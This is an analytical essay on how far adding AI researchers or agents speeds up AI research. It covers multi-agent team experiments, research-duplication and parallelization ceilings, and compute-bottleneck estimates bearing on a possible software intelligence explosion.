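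Output still grew more slowly than the teams did. Lines of code rose with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.31 for jobs with a fixed specification and 0.66 for open-ended jobs, where many approaches could work. Zarov and colleagues point out that the count of specialists leaves out the chief executive, so a team whose output grew in proportion to its full size would show an exponent of about 0.73. The open-ended figure is not far below that. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and eight specialists are too few to support firm conclusions about a thousand.

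Teams also fail when each member doubts that the others will do their part. Zarov and colleagues put groups of eight agents through a "stag hunt", a game in which each player can take a small certain payoff or try for a larger one that requires most of the group to join in. Over the course of training, the share of agents that tried for the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56%, even though training had rewarded the model only for collective results. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly focused on the risk that the others would not join. In another game, agents could contribute to a shared fund. By the end of training, they contributed about half of what they had, but between 94% and 97% when the group could punish those who held back.

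These games kept the group at eight, so they do not directly show what happens in larger teams. But a plan that needs every agent to do its part is less likely to work as the team grows. If each agent independently does its part 99% of the time, a plan that needs ten agents works about 90% of the time, and a plan that needs a thousand works about once in 23,000 attempts. An owner can overcome this with spare agents and checks, but must then use some of its agents to make the others reliable.

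Anthropic has tested larger groups, including one of 45 agents that shared a forum, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong summary of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The summary reports that agents readily start their own helpers but do not treat other agents as peers with separate goals. It also reports that groups seem to find highly parallel tasks far easier than others.

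### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

The largest fixed teams with published results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, and according to Zarov and colleagues, the scores rose with diminishing returns. On one task, translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, a hundred agents with only messaging tools organised themselves into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as sub-leads. On another, building a knowledge base, the same model kept a flat structure. The rising scores are good evidence that a hundred agents can be more useful than ten on a long job, but weaker evidence that teamwork itself helps, because a single agent recovered much of Avalon's improvement by writing more.

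Few measurements exist for teams of more than a hundred agents. Zarov and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues with more than a thousand agents, in which performance followed a logistic curve, rising quickly and then flattening. The most impressive result from a very large team is a single case, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether this was possible.

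OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

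At 50 tokens per second, one agent would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. If the search needed anything like that much text, running thousands of agents was the only way to finish it within a week. Measured by number of messages, the agents also spent very little effort on conversation, sending about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. This is closer to parallel work with occasional exchanges than to a debate among 10,000 participants.

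The case shows that a team of this size can produce a major result without being overwhelmed by the work of co-ordination, but not how many of the agents were necessary. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried running a single agent, and OpenAI reports no comparison between, say, a hundred agents and ten thousand on the same problem. A few agents might have found the proof while the others explored dead ends. Even then, the others might have been worth running, since nobody knew beforehand which approach would succeed.

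Several other things changed during the run. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used its Codex tool to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The successful agents also started with an important hint, because another group had just solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That solution took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. Comparing the two efforts doesn't show that Navier–Stokes needed a hundred times as many agents, because the problems differ in difficulty and OpenAI chose the size of each group without testing alternatives.

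### More jobs at once

Amdahl's law is so discouraging for large teams partly because it assumes a fixed job. Gustafson's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues mention as a natural next test, lets the job grow with the team. If N agents spend a fraction p of their time on parallel work, they complete (1 − p) + p × N times as much as one agent would in the same period. With p at 95%, a thousand agents do about 950 times as much as one, and a million do about 950,000 times as much. Five percent of sequential work made most of the million agents almost useless on a fixed job, but here it reduces their output by only five percent.

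When the jobs are entirely separate, even that loss disappears. A million agents that each translate a different document, or each look for faults in a different program, do not need to communicate or wait for one another. Correlated answers do not reduce how much work they complete, although a mistake that one copy tends to make will turn up in all the others' work. As long as each agent has its own share of computing power and tools, the last agent adds as much output as the first.

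An actor with a million systems could therefore split them into a thousand teams, each as large as its rival's entire workforce of a thousand, and give each team a different project. If its systems are as able as the rival's, each team should do about as well as that whole workforce, so the actor would complete about a thousand times as many projects despite the diminishing returns within each team. However, the thousandth project may be worth much less than the first, and research projects may also overlap or depend on one another's results.

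## How far can research be divided among more researchers?

Splitting a million systems into a thousand teams helps only if the teams produce different things, and in research they may not. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines, land and materials can double output. But if two research teams find the same new algorithm, the second team's work is mostly wasted. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) attributes this to ideas being nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once, so nobody needs a second copy. Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

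### The research equation

Growth economists have a standard equation for this, often called the Jones model:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology (for example, how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power), and the constant c sets the units. The duplication exponent λ (lambda) covers everything that makes a larger research effort less efficient at a given moment. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.75, progress is 1.68 times as fast, and if it is 0.5, 1.41 times. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is one, each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

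Suppose both sides in the running example put all their systems into research and start from the same technology. The side with a million progresses about 178 times as fast as the side with a thousand if λ is 0.75, and about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Both advantages are large, although when λ is 0.5 each of the million systems contributes on average about a thirtieth as much as each of the thousand.

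The gap in pace shrinks over time, because the larger side uses up the easier ideas sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With those values, the larger side's technology would approach about 8.7 times the smaller side's level if neither side copied the other or added researchers, and both would end up improving at the same percentage rate.

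### Why lambda is so hard to measure

Research effort and technology have mostly grown together, and fairly smoothly. During steady growth, the equation reduces to a simpler one:

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort grew by about 4% per year between 1930 and 2015. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology should then grow by 1.25% per year. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 gives the same rate, as does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6, so the growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. But a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 1,000 times if λ is 1, 178 times if it is 0.75, and 32 times if it is 0.5.

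When a field doubles its researchers and progresses no faster, the new people may be repeating one another's work, or the remaining problems may be harder. Telling these explanations apart would require putting teams of different sizes on the same problem from the same starting point, which human institutions rarely do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a λ of 0.6 for AI software and say they know of no good evidence for its value.

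The exponent λ may also fall as the number of researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. Later researchers would then have to work on tasks that are harder to divide, so an exponent that fitted the first thousand researchers would be too high for the last thousand.

### When research speeds itself up

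The ratio of λ to β is enough to answer one important question, which is whether progress keeps accelerating or dies down once AI systems do all the work of AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better researchers, who improve the software further, but ideas also become harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates both outcomes with imaginary AI systems that each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run one system, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 50% more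 papers than the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but nobody knows how far current software is from those limits.

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each doubling of software takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the standard equation, r is λ divided by β. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if r is below one.

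The value of r also affects how much the extra systems achieve without any feedback. A thousandfold increase in total research is about ten doublings. If r is 1.2, software improves by twelve doublings, or about 4,000-fold. The economy-wide values above imply an r of only 0.31, which is why the same increase improved technology less than ninefold.

Forethought relies most on an estimate from image recognition, where r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and raise it to 2.8 because better training methods also produce more capable systems, then to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 and then to 1.7 because hardware does not grow in their scenario, and finally to 1.2 because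 returns will probably get worse as software approaches its limits.

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses, and some move the estimate by far more than the distance between 1.2 and the dividing line at one. From this range and their other assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

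Chan, Winter and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though the 90% interval extends below one in two of them. Using the average values, Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling of software took 4.5 months, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half.

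Those averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and the λ value is suspiciously high. It implies that a side with a million researchers would progress nearly 16,000 times as fast as a side with a thousand. A small field may gain more than proportionally when new people bring new ideas, but this is unlikely to continue up to a million researchers. More likely, the estimate is high because the data cannot separate λ from β. The split between them affects timing even when r stays the same. If λ were 0.6 and β were lowered to keep r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

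### What the estimates leave out

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. One is that the existing estimates are based on the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the compute needed to run one. The returns to research on running efficiency could be higher or lower than those on training efficiency.

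The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, r would be lower than estimated when hardware is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

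Counting researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill counted everyone who had published a paper in the field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful, but a broader definition would include many who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts the estimate of r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Using a head count also means assuming that some number of weaker AI systems can match a more capable one, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

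Whether progress accelerates also depends on how much extra research effort better software provides. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies r by two other numbers: how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and how much research effort increases when capabilities improve by 1%. The product of all three must be above one for progress to accelerate without outside help. If r is 1.4, the product of the other two must exceed 0.71. If each 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.6% to research effort, progress would slow down even though r is above one.

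This link could be weak if some tasks still need people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of such tasks never reaches zero, however much AI technology improves.

All of these estimates come from a world with far fewer researchers than the one they are used to predict. Chan and colleagues note that the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. After full automation, the AI workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. They also estimate that a leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least 2 million human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. Automation alone could therefore produce roughly the thousandfold difference in the running example, which is well outside the range of the data.

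### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell argues that adding researchers cannot speed up technological progress without limit. In an interview with Epoch AI, where he is now head of economics, he said that the only constraint on technological growth in the Jones model is a lack of research inputs. In that model, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if λ is only 0.1. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots twice as quickly or cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, but until they have one, extra engineers cannot remove the wait.

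He calls such tools parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide the work, carry it out, co-ordinate and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. At any moment, these tools can keep only a certain number of researchers usefully employed. If P is that number, the rule is:

effective research input = R or P, whichever is smaller

Suppose both sides in the running example have tools that can use at most 50,000 researchers on a project. The side with a thousand systems can use them all, but the side with a million can use only 50,000, so its advantage in research input is fifty to one instead of a thousand to one. With λ at 0.75, it progresses 19 times as fast as its rival instead of 178 times. If the ceiling were a thousand or lower, the two sides would progress at the same pace. The larger side could still use its spare systems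 on other projects, each with its own ceiling.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. First, experiments and training runs consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, a company could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all would take so much space that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

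The other reason is co-ordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. The teams of agents measured so far find this difficult even with only a handful of members.

The ceiling also affects whether AI research can keep accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

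The table adds a moving ceiling to the standard equation, using invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.4. In this example, each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, the first doubling takes six months, and the number of researchers never falls below the ceiling.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
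|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 87% | about 3.5 years |
| 1.8-fold | 94% | about 7 years |
| 1.64-fold | 100% | never |
| 1.5-fold | 106% | never, because progress slows down |

A modest shortfall in the ceiling's growth doubles the wait for the acceleration, and a slightly larger shortfall prevents it. An r above one therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, but in Trammell's model an r below one still rules it out if other inputs stay fixed. The historical estimates of r can still help rule out an explosion, even though they can't establish that one will happen.

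### Can AI researchers raise the ceiling?

Some limits on human research teams would not apply to AI. Trammell accepts that replacing humans with machines could raise the ceiling greatly in one step, because new instances need no training and can share what they learn directly. He also expects that AI systems will not leave a laboratory to found a competitor, which some growth models treat as a major benefit.

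Part of the penalty for adding human researchers may come from hiring. A field that grows quickly has to hire people who are less talented or less interested than its existing researchers, so average quality falls. Copies of an AI model do not get worse as their number grows. If falling quality explains much of the historical penalty, λ should be higher for AI than for people.

Copies do have the opposite problem of being too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI teams are less varied than human teams of the same size. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones if developers invest enough in training instances differently.

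Researchers can also work on raising the ceiling. An owner with a million systems might assign some of them to build better simulators, planning software and ways of sharing results. But this work is also research, so it has its own sequential steps and a limit on how many systems can usefully take part. The number of AI researchers could still grow faster than these improvements raise the ceiling.

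Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent an intelligence explosion, or even delay one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. His argument that a ceiling exists is convincing, since the ten-minute factory is impossible under any plausible assumptions. But it doesn't establish whether the ceiling for AI research today is nearer to a thousand systems or a hundred million, and how much the larger side gains depends on that number.

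AI systems make it possible to measure the returns to adding researchers. Trammell proposes giving groups of agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. All the groups would start from the same technology, so differences between them would show the effect of group size separately from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better co-ordination tools would show how easily the limit on what extra agents contribute can be raised.

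### Faster thinking or more copies

Since faster thinking does not require anyone to divide the work, the duplication exponent in Davidson and Houlden's model applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. They consider an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, the thirtyfold increase in numbers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while the thirtyfold increase in speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. (Both figures would be higher if the model did not keep the computing power for experiments fixed.)

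Together the two changes multiply AI labour by 900 and progress by about 15. Other methods, mostly based on surveys of AI researchers, give speedups of 10 to 28 for the same company. Davidson and Houlden choose a more cautious median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easier improvements.

In the running example, a λ of 0.6 means that the side with a thousand systems could match the side with a million by thinking 63 times as fast. Speed becomes more valuable when research is harder to divide, so if λ were 0.3, the smaller side would need to think only 8 times as fast.

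The larger side, too, could run fewer systems at higher speed. If its chips let it run 100,000 systems at ten times the normal speed instead of a million at normal speed, its effective research labour rises about 2.5-fold when λ is 0.6. A rival that switches from a thousand systems to a hundred running ten times faster gains by the same factor, so the ratio of the two sides' effective research labour stays the same. Only a side whose chips can run systems faster than its rival's would improve its relative position this way.

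In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland examine the value of speed by imagining a company with much less time. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only 800 staff and one week, and none of its researchers is better than NormalCorp's median. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all world-class, and the equivalent of fifty years, so its advantage over NormalCorp is at least similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve very little should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to achieve a great deal. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

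Very little of that comes from having more researchers. To allow for diminishing returns, Greenblatt and Lifland choose staff sizes that imply an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Fifty times as many researchers make progress only about 3.2 times as fast, so the remaining factor of six has to come from greater speed and ability. If the exponent stayed at 0.3 up to a million researchers, the larger side in the running example would progress about 14 times as fast as its rival. The falling exponent is a softer limit than a ceiling, because extra researchers always help, though by less and less.

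The comparison only works if gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons to doubt that. People given only a week may spend most of it getting started. Research may also need labour and computing power in balance, as growing wheat needs land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, while one with a hundred times as much gains little. They reply that the computing power used in AI research has changed enormously since 2012 without an obvious point at which one input stopped being useful. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are fifty times slower than humans and no better than the median. To these aliens, today's human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp, and the aliens would have the same reasons to expect little from faster researchers.

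The aliens, though, would have had time to develop research methods suited to slow workers and plentiful chips, whereas SlowCorp has to use methods designed for a larger and faster staff. The thought experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly SlowCorp would do, and so how much AutomatedCorp would gain. It is a good test of whether someone's intuitions are consistent, but it contains no measurements.

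Faster thinking also doesn't speed up the chips that run the experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage that fifty years would give AutomatedCorp in long training runs, because only its researchers gain the extra time. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest training runs now take three months or more. A researcher who thinks fifty times as fast would experience such a run as a wait of more than twelve years.

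## Does AI research stall if computing power does not grow with AI labour?

An AI researcher who thinks of a better way to train models usually has to test it by training one model with the change and one without it, then comparing the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that such experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. A company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips could not give each of them as much computing power for experiments as its researchers have today.

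The extra researchers could still choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and learn more from each result. How much they speed up research depends on how far this extra thought can replace experiments.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists often use this formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments and L is AI labour, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight α, which Davidson sets at one half, is the importance of computing power at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below one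 whenever ρ is negative.

Sceptics at Epoch AI had argued from a ρ of −0.4, which corresponds to the elasticity of about 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI labour grows tenfold while computing power stays the same, the labour term in the formula becomes 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. Averaging that with the 1 for computing power gives 0.70, and raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, shows that progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. A hundred times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast, and a thousand times the labour makes it 4.9 times as fast. As labour keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times.

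The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero:

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

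Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. The exact value of ρ hardly matters if labour increases tenfold, but it matters more than almost anything else if labour increases a millionfold.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If a company divides its spending sensibly, each input's weight equals its share of the budget at the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At a ρ of −0.4, a weight of one third on labour and two thirds on computing power lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8, while reversing those weights raises it from 5.7 to 15.6.

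The formula also needs a point at which the two inputs are in balance, meaning that 1% more of either would help equally. Suppose the two sides in the running example have the same computing power for experiments, and ρ is −0.4. If that computing power is in balance with a thousand systems, the side with a million progresses 4.9 times as fast as its rival. If it is in balance with a single system, both sides are already close to the ceiling, and the larger side is only 15% faster. If it is in balance with a million, the smaller side has far more computing power than it can use well, and the larger side is 206 times as fast. Estimating the value of the extra systems therefore requires knowing how scarce experiments already are, as well as ρ.

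None of this applies if the larger side also has a thousand times as much computing power for experiments. Multiplying both AI labour and computing power by a thousand multiplies research effort by a thousand, before any penalty for duplicated work.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Factories may be a poor guide to AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had only 27 observations.

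Their method relies on the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily computing power can replace researchers, the more companies should have increased their computing power per employee in response. The elasticity is the percentage rise in computing power per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which is high enough that there would be no ceiling.

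Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. A method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it on a model close in size to the best current ones. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research computing power by the amount it used for training, to estimate how many near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

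The two estimates disagree because chips became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. In both, wages took a falling share of spending. When companies spend a growing share on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but they probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

The difference affects whether AI research can keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates as long as r, the measure of returns to research, is also above one. If the elasticity is below one, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

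Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. They took this ratio from press reports about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that year implies that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate would be wrong if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

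The assumption most weakens the version with near-frontier experiments. If research always gets a third as much computing power as training, the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changes, so the data cannot show what happens when it does. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model seems to fit so well. The model is left to estimate only how the number of employees moved with prices, and companies had many other reasons to hire. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

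The estimate of 2.58 from the version with raw computing power is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards only, and to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one would bring back a ceiling, though at equal weights that ceiling would be above 300.

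### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula on a thousandfold change. They also tend to cover short periods, and economists find higher values of ρ over longer ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever has become abundant. This might take a factory years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

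Greenblatt and Lifland point to the growth of computing power since 2012, which is also hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. The formula is symmetrical, so if ρ is −0.4, adding computing power without enough researchers should also become nearly useless. Suppose the computing power for AI experiments has grown 100,000 times as much as the research workforce since 2012. If the two inputs were in balance at the start, another 1% of computing power would now speed up progress by only about 0.01%, and a sensible company would spend about 1% of its research budget on computing power. The leading companies spend a far larger share and keep seeking more computing power.

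A defender of the low ceiling can answer that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, not computing power. The number of these experiments has not grown 100,000-fold and may even have fallen, so researchers and experiments could have stayed roughly in balance. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it has not.

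This reply is weaker because the world's experiments are split among separate research programmes. A developer that spends a hundred times as much on its best model can also spend a hundred times as much on testing. For example, it could always spend half the cost of its final training run on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of that run. The number of experiments per company would then stay the same, even as the world total fell because fewer companies could afford to compete.

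The defence also has the odd implication that, if today's researchers and experiments are roughly in balance, a company whose staff thought ten times more slowly would have almost no use for more computing power. Yet even slow researchers could run their existing tests on larger models or set a program to search through thousands of designs.

Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If an improved algorithm trains a model of a given ability with half the computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. If the same improvement also halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can double both its AI researchers and its experiments, so a low elasticity does no harm. But this only helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they always have to test near the frontier,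 better software moves the frontier too, and they can run no more experiments than before.

How much researchers can learn from small models is one of the main points in dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Many of the gains were invisible, or much weaker, in small experiments. One explanation is that large gains require large models. Another is that developers expected to keep building larger models and looked for methods that would suit them. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that don't depend on larger models.

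AI researchers could also design better experiments. Davidson mentions stopping unpromising runs early, generating better ideas to test and making every part of the software more efficient. These options have few close equivalents in a washing machine factory. A large group of copies would also have an advantage if it could pool its experience. If an advance takes a thousand experiments, a human researcher may see ten of them closely, while each copy could learn from all thousand.

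Research also does not have to follow the path that needs the most computing power. Developers might make progress by building better tools around existing models or by collecting data from their use. In the constant-elasticity formula, the scarcer input limits progress, but if there are several routes to better AI, progress can continue as long as one of them avoids the shortage.

Davidson's most direct argument is that a low ceiling on the speed of progress is hard to believe. At a ρ of −0.4, even trillions of researchers far smarter than any human could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, which would already exceed the 5.7 ceiling. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and a sceptic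 could accept the low ceiling.

The survey is also about ability, while comparing a million systems with a thousand equally able ones is about numbers. Davidson expects a shortage of computing power to limit the gains from adding researchers more than the gains from making them smarter or faster. The economists' estimates concern workers of roughly constant ability, so they fit the equal-ability comparison better than a population of AI systems that keeps getting smarter. An owner who only adds copies therefore has more reason to worry about a low ceiling than one who improves the model.

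His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. For that range, the table above shows that a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 to 32 times as fast, and a millionfold increase 24 to 1,000 times. Although he argues against a low ceiling, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10% to 40%. He defines this as better software doing as much for AI training, in less than a year and without new hardware, as a 100,000-fold increase in computing power would.

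### Other places where the loop can weaken

Computing power for experiments is one of several inputs to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. A shortage of inputs can weaken either half of this loop.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments and human labour for anything that AI cannot yet do, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing. It also takes inference compute, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so a company with a brilliant model but few chips gets little research from it. Turning better algorithms into more capable AI takes data and computing power for training. In an extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding, each new algorithm works only above a certain scale, so capabilities eventually stop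 improving unless training runs grow, however many algorithms the AI researchers discover.

Software can also limit progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power it needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some processes also have their own limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. AI research might therefore progress rapidly only until the AI systems have made all the improvements they are good at making.

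More capable AI brings in revenue, which can relieve some of the shortages by paying for more chips and data. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a developer whose share holds steady would have roughly ten times as much after two years. An explosion that took only a few months would be over before many new chips arrived, but a slower acceleration could use new hardware as it became available.

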